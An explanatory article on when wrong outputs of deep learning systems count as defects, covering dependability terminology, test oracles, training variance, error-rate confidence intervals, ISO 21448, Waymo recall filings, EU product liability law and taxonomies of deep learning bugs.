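# Wrong Decisions by Deep Learning Systems as Defects: Definitions, Catalogues and Severity

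## What can go wrong in a deep learning system without a crash?

A deep learning system is a software system in which a trained neural network computes at least one decision, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or what a road sign means. A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions. A training procedure adjusts the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, until the network's answers match a set of examples. Such a system can fail like any other program, with a crash, a hang or an error message. It can also run to the end and give a wrong answer without reporting anything unusual. Engineers call a bug that causes this a silent bug. But systems in which nobody can find a bug also give wrong answers, and researchers, security bodies and regulators differ on when a wrong answer is a defect and when it is an ordinary mistake.

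### From camera to brakes

A car with a camera and a network that classifies road signs approaches a stop sign. Ordinary software crops the sign from the picture, shrinks it to, say, 32 by 32 pixels and rescales the brightness values to the range the network takes as input. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so 3,072 numbers enter the network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, and the last layer outputs one score for each kind of sign. Ordinary software then picks the highest score, looks up the matching name in a list and passes "stop" to the program that controls the brakes. Five things determine what happens in these steps, and most of them were settled long before the drive.

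The program that builds and trains a model can contain a mistake and still run. In this program, a developer chooses the model's layers and a loss function, the formula that measures how far an answer is from the right one. Training adjusts the model to reduce that measure. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) reproduces a script from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow that uses the wrong loss function. The network had to pick one class out of several, but the loss function treated every class as a separate yes-or-no question. The script ran, but its developer complained of "bad performance" and could not find the reason.

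The training data, thousands of labelled photographs, matter as much. If none of them shows a stop sign under snow, the network has had no chance to learn what one looks like. Data can also become outdated. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes data drift from concept drift. In data drift, a deployed model meets a different mix of inputs from the one it learned on, as it would in a new country with unfamiliar signs. In concept drift, the relation between input and right answer changes, as it would if a law gave an old sign a new meaning.

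Almost all developers leave the arithmetic to a framework, a library such as TensorFlow or PyTorch that runs it on graphics chips. Either the library or the chip can return a wrong number without reporting an error.

Training produces the weights. They depend on the program, the data, the framework and chance, but they belong in a separate category because they turn the pixels into a label, and because they can perform badly even when the program, data and framework had no faults.

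Faults can also lie in the surrounding software, which crops and rescales its input, looks up names and applies the brakes. Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* that machine learning code is a small part even of the component that contains it. They cite a case in which a fault in an output server channel, outside the learning component, broke the system's interactive learning. Some of the deployment faults that Yu and colleagues list are even simpler, such as a wrong file path or an outdated model that nobody replaced.

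Other authors divide the system differently. Yu and colleagues use six layers, from the service that users see down to the infrastructure. The 2024 paper on fault localization puts root causes in the program code, the framework or the data. It leaves out the weights, which are a result when the aim is to find root causes. Definitions disagree about whether bad weights can be a defect in their own right.

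### Fault, error and failure

Engineers had terms for what goes wrong in a computing system before deep learning. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. It is active when it produces an error and dormant otherwise.

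Suppose the training photographs stored each pixel in the order red, green, blue, and the car's camera software delivers blue, green, red. This mismatch is the fault. It stays dormant on a black-and-white sign, since a grey pixel has three equal values and swapping them changes nothing. A red stop sign activates it, and the array in memory now describes a blue sign, which is the error. The error spreads through the layers of the network, but the sign's eight-sided outline is often enough to produce the right label anyway. If "speed limit" gets the highest score instead, the classifier has failed, and its failure is an external fault for the braking program. That program's state is now wrong, and if the car drives through the junction without stopping, the car has failed too. A map listing a stop sign at that spot could have interrupted this chain, a safeguard that Avižienis and colleagues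 call protective redundancy.

The camera code and the training code are each correct alone, but they use different colour orders. If the training photographs had also been in blue-first order, the network would have harmlessly learned stop signs in that form. A reviewer who read only one of the two pieces of code would find nothing to correct.

Avižienis and colleagues also classify failures by what goes wrong and by whether the user is warned. The misread sign is a content failure, because the information is wrong, as opposed to a timing failure, in which it comes too early or too late. It is also unsignaled, because the user gets no warning. Their term "silent failure" can be confused with the "silent bug" of the deep learning literature. A silent failure means that the system delivers no service at all, whereas a system with a silent bug keeps delivering answers, some of them wrong.

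The standards also disagree on the terms. A shared vocabulary from three standards bodies, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017), lists three meanings for "error": a human action that produces an incorrect result, a difference between a computed value and the correct one, and an erroneous state of the system. Only the last fits the chain above. "Fault", with "bug" as a synonym, has five meanings, and "failure" has two. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, notes that the terms lack consistent meanings across standards and domains, and adopts definitions from this vocabulary in which a fault is the manifestation of an error. This reverses the order in the chain above, where a fault causes an error. Machine learning researchers also use "test error" for the share of wrong answers, which come at the end of the chain.

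The 2004 definitions by Avižienis and colleagues are important for learned behaviour because they define failure by what the system is for, not by its written description. A system can comply with its specification and still fail its users, in which case the specification was at fault. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable".

### No line to blame

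In a conventional sign reader, a programmer might have written a rule that answers "stop" if the shape has eight sides and is mostly red. If the programmer typed six instead of eight, a colleague could trace the wrong answer back to that line.

Developers of a neural network write the procedure that derives its decision logic from data, so no line of code contains that logic. If the first layer of the sign reader connects all 3,072 inputs to 256 units, that layer alone has 786,432 weights. A developer who sees the sign reader fail can print every weight in a debugger, but the rule that octagons mean "stop" isn't written in any of them. The developer won't find a typing error among the weights either, because training set their values.

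The fault is harder to find because it may have taken effect during a training run that ended normally months before the failure. Yu and colleagues add that faults can stay hidden for a while because the system tolerates them.

Tools that search for such faults had only partial success as of 2024. Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh report that DeepLocalize, which analyses traces from a training run, detected the bug in 34 of 40 faulty programs but found its root cause in only 21. Their own tool, FL4Deep, which also examines the data and the deployment steps, was 84% accurate for data problems and 69% accurate for wrong loss functions on 100 faulty scripts. Both tools were tested on programs already known to contain a fault, whereas a developer whose system misreads a stop sign does not know at the start whether the program contains one.

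### What makes a label wrong

Someone has to notice that an answer is wrong before anyone can trace its cause. Software testers do this with a test oracle, which *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour. An oracle is easy to write for a program that squares a number, because it only has to check that the output o equals i² for input i.

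Recognizing a crash as a failure requires no such formula. Barr and colleagues describe an implicit oracle, which requires neither a specification nor domain knowledge and works for nearly all programs. The few exceptions include programs built to find crashes. Fuzzing, which feeds a program random inputs until it breaks, depends on this oracle.

In their definitions, D is the oracle a tester has and G is an ideal one that always gives the right verdict. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct, so that D(a) implies G(a) for any behaviour a. It is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, so that G(a) implies D(a). If D is "the program did not crash", it is very nearly complete, since correct behaviour seldom includes a crash, but it is not sound, since it accepts "speed limit" for a stop sign just as it accepts "stop".

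Testers cannot specify the expected output for every input, as *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) concludes, because there are too many possible inputs. A 32-by-32 colour picture with 256 levels per value, for example, can take 256 to the power 3,072 forms, a number with about 7,400 digits. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) makes the stronger claim that the output of a learning system cannot be specified in advance at all, because a model learns and predicts it. That is too strong for road signs, since anyone who can drive can label a single photograph. But nobody can supply a rule that covers every photograph, and paying people to look at millions of them is expensive.

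Testers therefore use substitutes, and *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) lists the popular ones. A metamorphic relation states how outputs for related inputs should compare. For example, making a photograph of a sign slightly brighter should not change the label a network gives it. If the label does change, at least one of the two answers is wrong, even if no one knows the right one. A network that misreads both versions in the same way still passes the test. Cross-referencing compares several systems built for the same task and treats disagreement as a possible error. But separate systems can make the same mistake, for example if they learned from the same mislabelled photographs. The remaining substitute is a count over many answers rather than a check on any single one.

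### Accuracy and chance

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the labels. Developers measure it on a test set of photographs they kept out of training, because a network can do well on the photographs it was trained on and still do badly on new ones. If the sign reader gets 9,800 of 10,000 test photographs right, its accuracy is 98%.

A developer who accepts a network with 98% accuracy on 10,000 inputs accepts 200 wrong answers without choosing which ones. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020) therefore concludes that one unexpected output in one test case does not necessarily indicate a bug. In conventional software, such as a program that squares numbers, a single wrong result is enough to prove a bug exists.

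The code that computes accuracy can also be wrong, and this was the other fault in the Stack Overflow script. Because the script used a binary loss function, the framework, Keras, computed "accuracy" as the share of correct yes-or-no answers, one for each class. With twenty classes, a network that confidently picks the wrong class still gets eighteen of the twenty answers right, so it scores 90% on an example it has misclassified.

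Even when accuracy is measured correctly, it varies from one training run to the next, because training starts from random weights and shuffles the examples. A number called the random seed determines both. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports 500 trainings of one network that differed only in the seed, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracies around 90.5% were as common as accuracies around 91.0%. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found pairs of seeds whose accuracies on CIFAR-10 differed by more than a percentage point, even after long training. It also found that gains on the test set from retraining had almost no correlation with gains on unseen data, so the higher-scoring networks were not really better.

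Two networks with the same accuracy can also be wrong about different pictures. Researchers call this disagreement churn. If two sign-reading networks are each 98% accurate on 10,000 test photographs, each misreads 200, and they might disagree on anywhere from 0 to 400. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) cites earlier work in which changing a single bit of the starting weights led to a very different network.

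Variation between training runs makes defects harder to find and repairs harder to check. A fault that lowers accuracy by half a percentage point can be smaller than the spread between seeds, so a single training run will not reveal it. Changing a line and rerunning the program to see whether the failure has gone, the usual check on a repair, also proves little here. A stop sign that the model misclassified may be classified correctly after retraining because the repair worked, or because the new run happened to make its mistakes on other inputs.

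When a system labels a stop sign "speed limit", the error could have started in any of the five places, and a developer cannot tell which from the label alone.

| Where the cause lies | What happened | What a developer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training program | The loss function treats a choice among signs as separate yes-or-no questions | Training ends normally; the network is mediocre |
| Training data | Annotators labelled a batch of stop signs "speed limit" | Accuracy looks fine if the test set has the same mistake |
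| Framework or hardware | A library routine returns wrong sums on one type of chip | The same weights give "stop" on another machine |
| Learned weights | Code, data and library are in order, but this run learned a poor rule for faded signs | A network trained with another seed reads the sign correctly |
| Surrounding software | The car loads the list of sign names in a different order from the one used in training | The highest score is in the right position; the name attached to it is wrong |

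## When is a wrong output a defect?

Before a developer looks for the cause of a misread stop sign, someone has to decide whether the misreading is a defect at all. Zhang, Harman and colleagues offer a definition in *Machine Learning Testing*, their 2019 survey. A machine learning bug, they write, is "any imperfection in a machine learning item" that makes the existing conditions differ from the required ones. This settles nothing about the stop sign until someone says what is required of the sign reader, and people give at least four answers:

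- The label criterion requires the right label for every input, so every wrong output is a failure.
- The rate criterion requires errors to stay below a stated share of all inputs. One wrong label breaches nothing.
- The computation criterion requires the software to compute what the algorithm, or a trusted reference implementation of it, would compute from the same numbers.
- The risk criterion requires the system to behave without creating unreasonable risk, whatever the labels are.

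Zhang and colleagues also use the word "bug" in two ways. Just before their formal definition, they apply it to the difference between existing and required behaviour, which would make the misread sign itself a bug. In the formal definition, the bug is the imperfection that causes this difference, so the misread sign is only evidence of a bug. They add that a bug may be in the data, the learning program or the framework, but they do not list learned weights.

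### Every wrong label

Ordinary software is normally judged by the label criterion. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025), a textbook on building products around trained models, gives the example of a function that returns the day after a given date. If it returns the wrong day for even one date, it has a bug, even if its developers decide that fixing it isn't worth the money. An accuracy of 99% would not be considered good for such a function.

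By this criterion, an output of "speed limit" is a failure whenever the picture shows a stop sign. Anyone who can read the sign can judge this without knowing the network's error rate, the library it runs on or what the car did next.

The criterion is much less useful to the people who have to act on it, because practically every network makes some mistakes and so would count as defective for as long as it is in use. Morovati and colleagues therefore do not treat a single misclassification as proof of a fault.

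*Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) adds that a misclassified input has many similar inputs close to it that reveal the same weakness. If the network misreads a photograph of a stop sign, it will probably misread the photograph again with one row of pixels cropped, or with the brightness turned up by 1%. A tester could therefore report one bug or ten thousand, depending mostly on how many variants they try. The paper keeps the word "bug" but redefines the purpose of testing as finding or constructing bugs that help to improve the model. Its main illustration is adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a model err.

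### The model as a specification

Kästner would rather drop the term "model bug" and talk about how well a model fits its task. He starts by asking, "Correct with regard to what?" Engineers verify a program by checking it against a specification, and validate it by checking that it meets the customer's needs. Suppose a date function follows a specification written for the Gregorian calendar, but the customer wanted the Hebrew one. The function passes verification, so its code has no bug, but it fails validation because the specification is wrong.

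The sign reader has no such specification, since nobody can write down a rule that covers every photograph. Its developers have a general aim and labelled examples, and training infers a rule from the examples. Kästner compares this with the work of a requirements engineer, who interviews users and infers from their answers what a program should do. Both generalize from particular cases, and neither can prove that the result is right. The learned model then plays the role that a specification has in ordinary development. The implementation is the software that runs the model, most of which is generated by tools.

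In the sign reader, the weights then specify which pictures count as stop signs. If the software applies them correctly but labels a stop sign "speed limit", it has met its specification, but the specification is a poor match for real signs. A developer should ask whether the training photographs were representative, much as a requirements engineer asks whether the interviews reached the right people. Before the textbook appeared, El-Soufi and Fleischmann (2020) told students in their lecture slides, *SE4AI Requirements and Risks*, that AI models are specifications and that a wrong result from a correct implementation could mean a wrong model.

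Kästner argues that there is no written rule against which to check the network's answer. This argument does not depend on randomness. Most trained models give the same output each time they receive the same input, so the network would label the same photograph "speed limit" every time.

The argument is persuasive about single predictions but less so about the word "defect". Avižienis and colleagues count a flawed specification among the faults that can make a system fail, so someone can accept that the model is a specification and still call the misread sign a failure caused by a fault. Comparing a model to a specification is also strained, because people can read a written specification and object to it before anyone builds anything. Kästner concedes that most learned models are hard to interpret and therefore harder to validate.

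Some requirements also exist before training begins, and testers can check them without a full specification. Metamorphic relations are one kind, and Kästner himself gives examples. If customer x′ differs from customer x only in having a higher income, a model f that sets credit limits should never suggest a lower limit for x′, so f(x) ≤ f(x′). A model that looks for cancer in scans should give the same answer after someone crops out the scanner's identification label in the corner.

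Other known requirements concern abilities, such as handling negation. A program that judges whether a review is positive should not classify "It isn't a lousy customer service" as negative. Testers can use a template to generate hundreds of such sentences with known answers. Kästner calls behaviours and invariants of this kind partial specifications.

These invariants specify very little of the correct behavior. A sign reader that answered "speed limit" to every picture would pass any check on cropping or brightening. Kästner also allows that some invariants need to hold only for most inputs, in which case one violation again proves nothing. A more important requirement is that the car must stop at stop signs. Developers knew this before they collected any photographs, but they couldn't write down how to recognize a stop sign.

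### A limit of 5%

The rate criterion allows a network some mistakes but limits how often it can make them. Suppose the maker of the sign reader has promised that it will misread at most 5% of signs. Misreading the stop sign is then one error among others, and the sign reader is defective only if its true error rate, over all the signs the car will meet, is above 5%.

Nobody can observe that rate directly. A tester who tries 1,000 photographs and counts 62 errors has an observed rate of 6.2%, which looks like a breach. But another 1,000 photographs would have produced a somewhat different count. The usual way to allow for this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, if many testers repeated the exercise with fresh photographs, about 95% of their ranges would contain the true rate. For an observed rate p in n trials, a common approximation is

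p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.062 and n = 1,000, the square root is about 0.0076, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.015, so the interval runs from about 4.7% to 7.7%. Since it includes the 5% limit, the tester has not shown a breach. If the tester finds 620 errors in 10,000 photographs, the observed rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 5.7% to 6.7%. The whole interval is now above the limit, so the tester has shown a breach.

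| Errors in 1,000 trials | What the 95% interval supports |
|---|---|
| 38 or fewer | The true rate is below 5% |
| 39 to 65 | Neither conclusion |
| 66 or more | The true rate is above 5% |

If a customer and the maker dispute the result in the middle row, 62 errors in 1,000 trials, neither can prove whether the sign reader keeps the promise. At an observed rate of 6.2%, the whole interval lies above 5% only after about 1,550 trials. A contract or regulation that uses the rate criterion should therefore also specify who has to prove what.

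Much lower limits take many more test cases to check. If a tester sees no errors in n trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the same level of confidence. Showing that a sign reader errs less than once in 100,000 signs would take about 300,000 photographs without a mistake. Kästner notes that 99% accuracy may be exceptionally good for predicting cancer and terrible for preventing aircraft collisions, so some systems do need limits this low.

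The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Ten consecutive video frames of one stop sign are closer to one independent trial than to ten. *Machine Learning Testing* warns that test data usually don't fully represent future data, which is one reason to keep testing after release.

The limit itself can be wrong, even if the network demonstrably meets it. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 test photographs show stop signs, and the network misreads all 400 but gets everything else right. Its error rate is 4%, with an interval of about 3.6% to 4.4%, so it meets the requirement even though it never recognizes a stop sign. Hollander (2025), in slides for Foretellix, a company that works on verifying autonomous vehicles, calls this kind of problem a "spec bug", meaning that the stated requirements fail to capture what people want. Hollander thinks spec bugs are perhaps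 "the biggest killer in AI-based autonomy", though Foretellix has an interest in the problem.

The obvious fix is a separate limit for stop signs, but more detailed requirements need a lot more data to test. Only 400 photographs count towards the stop-sign limit. If the network misreads 25 of them, the observed rate is 6.25% and the interval runs from about 3.9% to 8.6%, so the result falls in the middle row again.

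Often there is no stated requirement to breach. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) reports that testing is still largely limited to properties of the model, such as predictive performance, and leaves out requirements from the surrounding system, such as robustness or speed. If nobody has set a limit, we can't use the rate criterion to decide whether the stop sign error is a defect.

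### Same numbers, same answer

Under the computation criterion, a wrong output is a defect only if the software did the network's arithmetic incorrectly, regardless of what was on the road. To apply it, a developer saves the input picture and the network's weights, then runs both through a second program that is slow, simple and well checked. If that program also outputs "speed limit", the car's software has no defect. If it outputs "stop", the car's software has a defect, even if the two programs agree on every other picture.

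Even Kästner accepts the word "bug" for faults in machine learning libraries. He points out that these libraries have specifications, and developers test them mostly like traditional software.

Computers round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, so the developer has to allow some tolerance. If "stop" scores 4.1000 and "speed limit" scores 4.0999, a rounding difference within that tolerance can produce the wrong label even though neither program has breached the criterion.

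Whether an output counts as a defect can also depend on the reference used to judge it. In the Stack Overflow script that used the wrong loss function, Keras computed exactly the function that the developer had asked for. The script was therefore correct according to the Keras documentation, but defective by the standard method for choosing one class out of several. The same problem arises with the car whose camera delivers colours in the wrong order. A reference program that starts at the network's input also receives the swapped colours and produces the same output as the car, so the comparison reveals the defect only if the reference starts at the camera.

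### Hazards without a malfunction

Engineers who build cars have to deal with dangerous misreadings whether or not anyone calls them bugs. An older road-vehicle standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, such as a failing memory chip that corrupts a weight. It does not cover a sign reader that works as designed but can't recognize a stop sign under snow. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such cases.

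Its central term is "functional insufficiency", which takes two forms. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the system can technically do, such as a network's poor recognition of half-covered signs. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in the description of how the system should behave, such as a missing rule for what the car should do when it meets a red octagon it can't read. Either can go unnoticed until a triggering condition, here the snow, leads to hazardous behaviour.

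ISO 21448 aims for the absence of unreasonable risk rather than the absence of wrong labels. Its users may leave an insufficiency in place if they show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They can also reduce the risk without changing the network, by adding a map of stop signs or keeping the car off the road when it snows. The dispute over whether a model can have bugs hardly matters when applying the standard, because a network that fits its task badly, in Kästner's sense, has a performance insufficiency, and the manufacturer must deal with it if it creates a hazard.

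### What counts as a defect in a recall

American law on vehicle recalls also depends on risk. The United States Code's *§30102. Definitions* (2011) defines "defect" circularly, as including "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". The word "performance" brings in driving decisions. The limit comes from the definition of motor vehicle safety, which the current text on govinfo, the federal publishing site, defines as protecting the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury in them. A manufacturer that decides a defect bears on safety must report this to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and carry out a recall.

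Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has filed several such reports about the decisions of its driving software. The closest to the misread stop sign is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in July 2026. In six events in Phoenix that April, its cars did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. In May, seven more cars entered closed lanes near San Francisco by driving between the cones. Waymo said the software in the second group may have failed to recognize the construction zone, prioritized avoiding other hazards, or both. It did not state whether a neural network had made the misjudgement.

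In the other filings, Waymo also described the defect as something the car does. The form has a separate field for the cause, which Waymo left empty or marked "not reported" in all four filings from May 2025 to July 2026. Each time, it stated that 100% of the affected vehicles had the defect. The cars all ran versions of software with the same weakness, so each had the defect, even if it had never come near a closed ramp. In a recall for a bad batch of bolts, by contrast, some cars may be fine.

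A wrong output can be a defect even when every part of the system does what its designers intended. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo had designed its software to avoid getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. This feature did not cause the problem until a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software then sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the bus's path. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Its safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, among other evidence, and still decided to recall 3,067 vehicles.

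A defect also doesn't require the system to misperceive anything. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which lists no other event, Waymo decided four days later to recall 3,791 vehicles. The company first changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding. This reduced the danger before there was a final repair, which makes sense as a remedy if the defect is an unreasonable risk but little sense if it is a mistaken computation.

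These recalls are weaker evidence about the meaning of "defect" than they may seem, because a filing records a manufacturer's decision and not a court's ruling. A company may file a recall to settle a matter with its regulator without conceding much. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers collisions with gates and chains, none of which injured anyone. Waymo finished installing improved software in December 2024 but decided on the recall the following May, when NHTSA had been investigating for a year. It said the recall was "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations". Waymo had also been discussing with the agency how to compare the risk of automated cars with other risks.

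It is also hard to tell when such a defect is gone. All affected cars had the new construction-zone software by the end of June 2026, but *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Waymo responded with another recall, of 4,488 vehicles, and stopped freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. A second recall that day concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which something briefly blocked the car's view of an officer whose directions it had been following, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). In the same month, NHTSA began to examine whether the school-bus update had failed, since most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had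 installed the update.

### What people are entitled to expect

Recall law is meant to prevent accidents, while product liability law decides who pays after one. The European Union's new product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) changed that date from December 9. The 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products.

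The new directive extends the definition of "product" to software, according to a European Parliament summary. Its recital 13, highlighted by the legal news service DataGuidance, treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people can be expected to use the product and whether it can keep learning after release. A product can be defective even if its manufacturer was not careless. A better product does not by itself make an older one defective, so a victim could not win just by showing that a newer network correctly reads a stop sign that the older one misread.

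Article 7 doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, or whether people are entitled to expect a car to read signs as well as an average driver, a careful driver or the best available machine. The choice of standard could decide a case about a stop sign covered in snow, though it may not matter for one in clear daylight. The victim also has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when the decision depended on millions of weights. Article 10 therefore lets a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

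If a system misreads a sign and nobody is harmed, nobody has a claim under the directive. American regulators can receive a defect report after a single event in an empty car, as they did in Waymo's recall over the flooded road.

### Where the verdicts differ

The four criteria give different results even for simple cases. In the table, the maker has promised an error rate of at most 5%, and the software does what its designers intended unless otherwise noted.

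| Case | Label | Rate | Computation | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network misreads one snow-covered stop sign, its error rate is 2%, and a map makes the car stop anyway | Failure | No defect | No defect | Probably no defect |
| The network misreads every stop sign, which is 4% of all signs, and the car drives through | Failure | No defect | No defect | Defect |
| The network misreads 620 of 10,000 signs, all of them parking signs that the car does not use | Failure | Defect | No defect | No defect |
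| A chip returns a wrong sum, but "stop" still gets the highest score | No failure | No defect | Defect | Probably no defect |
| The network reads the stop sign correctly, and the car slows down but drives on | No failure | No defect | No defect | Defect |

The criteria can conflict because one applies to a single answer, another to a large sample of answers, another to the arithmetic, and another to a car in traffic. Only the computation criterion gives the same result wherever the car is driven. A network that misreads 3% of signs in Arizona may misread 8% in a country with snow and unfamiliar signs, and so become defective by the rate criterion without any change to its weights. By the risk criterion, the owner of a car that can't read signs under snow could remove the defect by not driving it in winter.

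## How have studies of bug reports classified wrong outputs?

Software engineers who catalogue bugs usually collect problems that developers reported or repaired, and in practice they treat a problem as a bug if somebody fixed it. This lets them avoid the dispute over what makes a wrong output a defect. Most of the material comes from Stack Overflow and from GitHub, a site where developers store code and its history. A commit is one recorded change to the code, and an issue is a problem that a user or developer has written up.

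In 2012, Thung and colleagues published an early catalogue of 500 bug reports and fixes from three open-source projects, Apache Mahout, Lucene and OpenNLP. They recorded how often each type of bug occurred, how severe it was and how much work it took to fix. All of these bugs were in the machine learning or text-processing software itself. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues classified 175 bugs in programs that used TensorFlow, identifying seven kinds of root cause and four kinds of symptom. Later researchers built on both lists.

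### Black digits

Islam, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics*, extended this approach to five libraries: Caffe, Keras, TensorFlow, Theano and Torch. They collected Stack Overflow posts that were tagged with a library's name, contained code and had at least a handful more upvotes than downvotes. They read all 2,716 posts and found 415 bugs, counting one wherever the best accepted answer corrected how the code used the library. They also took 100 random GitHub commits per library with "fix" in the title. Some commits fixed several bugs, so these 500 commits yielded 555, including 348 from the Keras commits.

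Two of the researchers labelled the bugs independently. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was close to zero after the first 5% of posts, reached 82% after a training session and later passed 90%. The labels therefore follow rules the two had to work out together, and other researchers might have settled on different ones.

Each bug received a type, a root cause and an effect. Wrong outputs come under three of the effects:

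- Incorrect functionality means that the software behaves in an unexpected way without any error or warning.
- Bad performance typically means that the model trains successfully but has poor accuracy when someone evaluates or uses it.
- Data corruption means that data becomes corrupted as it flows through the network, so the user receives unexpected outputs.

The remaining effects are crashes, hangs and running out of memory.

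In one example of incorrect functionality, a developer wanted to display a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images. The data gave each pixel's brightness as a fraction between 0 and 1, and the developer's code converted these fractions to integers by dropping everything after the decimal point. Every value below 1 became 0, so the picture came out black. Multiplying by 255 before the conversion solves the problem.

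The developer noticed this bug because the program drew the picture. If the same line had prepared images for training, the network would have learned from almost entirely black pictures, and the developer would have seen poor accuracy, which counts as bad performance. One could also call the bug data corruption in both cases. Which of the three categories a bug falls into therefore depends partly on where someone notices the damage.

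### How common, and how severe?

In the Stack Overflow data, more than 66% of bugs caused a crash and 12% caused incorrect functionality. Bad performance accounts for about another 13% and data corruption for 5%, if each library counts in proportion to its bugs. So about 30% of these bugs led to wrong or poor outputs. The GitHub commits give a much less stable picture:

| Library | Crashes, Stack Overflow | Crashes, GitHub | Incorrect functionality, Stack Overflow | Incorrect functionality, GitHub |
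|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffe | 40% | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| Keras | 61% | 86% | 13% | 0% |
| TensorFlow | 77% | 92% | 7% | 0% |
| Theano | 70% | 20% | 11% | 59% |
| Torch | 60% | 16% | 16% | 42% |

About 8% of all 555 GitHub bugs caused incorrect functionality, but the average of the five libraries' rates is 22%. The overall figure is lower because Keras, which has a rate of zero, accounts for a large share of the bugs. The rates for Keras and TensorFlow are probably zero because more than half of the bugs in their commits arose when a new version of a library changed its API, the set of functions that programs can call. A program that calls a function by an outdated name generally stops with an error.

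Islam and colleagues nevertheless concluded that bugs have similar effects in both sources. For each effect, they used a t-test to check whether the average of the five Stack Overflow percentages differed from the average of the five GitHub percentages by more than chance would explain. For incorrect functionality, the p-value was 0.54, far above the usual limit of 0.05, so the test did not show a difference.

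That is not evidence that the two distributions are alike, because with five numbers on each side the test could detect only very large differences. The percentages in the table give a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the averages that runs from 21 points lower on GitHub to 36 points higher. A t-test also compares only averages, so Theano's increase of 48 points is partly offset by decreases for Caffe, Keras and TensorFlow.

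The paper is also misleading about severity. Its abstract calls data bugs and logic bugs the "most severe bug types", but the only support is that they appear more than 48% of the time. The paper also calls crashes the most severe effect because they are the most common. The study did not measure how much any of the bugs harmed developers or users. A crash during training may waste an afternoon, while a model that learned from black pictures might go into use, and the study gives no basis for ranking one above the other.

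### Sorting by cause

In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) chose to sort faults by what the developer had got wrong rather than by the effects. They examined 1,059 artefacts about TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch: 477 Stack Overflow discussions, 311 commits, and 271 issues and proposed code changes. Only 149 of these concerned a fault specific to deep learning. Most of the rest concerned ordinary programming errors or problems in the framework, or described no fault at all.

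They also interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, for 37 minutes on average, and these conversations added 226 more examples. The resulting taxonomy is a tree with 92 specific fault types at the ends of its branches, 27 of which came only from the interviews. It has five main branches:

- Model: the network has the wrong structure, such as too many layers or a layer of the wrong kind.
- Tensors and inputs: an array of numbers, which developers call a tensor, has the wrong shape, type or format.
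- Training: something is wrong with the training data, its preparation, the loss function or the settings of the training run.
- GPU usage: the program uses the graphics chip incorrectly.
- API: the program calls the framework's functions in the wrong way.

The taxonomy has no branch for wrong outputs. One interviewee had loaded data with the channels, such as the colour values of an image, first instead of last, and recalled that it "actually was a silent bug and it was running". This fault belongs under wrong inputs, alongside arrays of the wrong shape, which often stop a program at once. Readers have to work out for themselves which of the 92 fault types produce wrong answers without a warning, and for many types the answer depends on the program.

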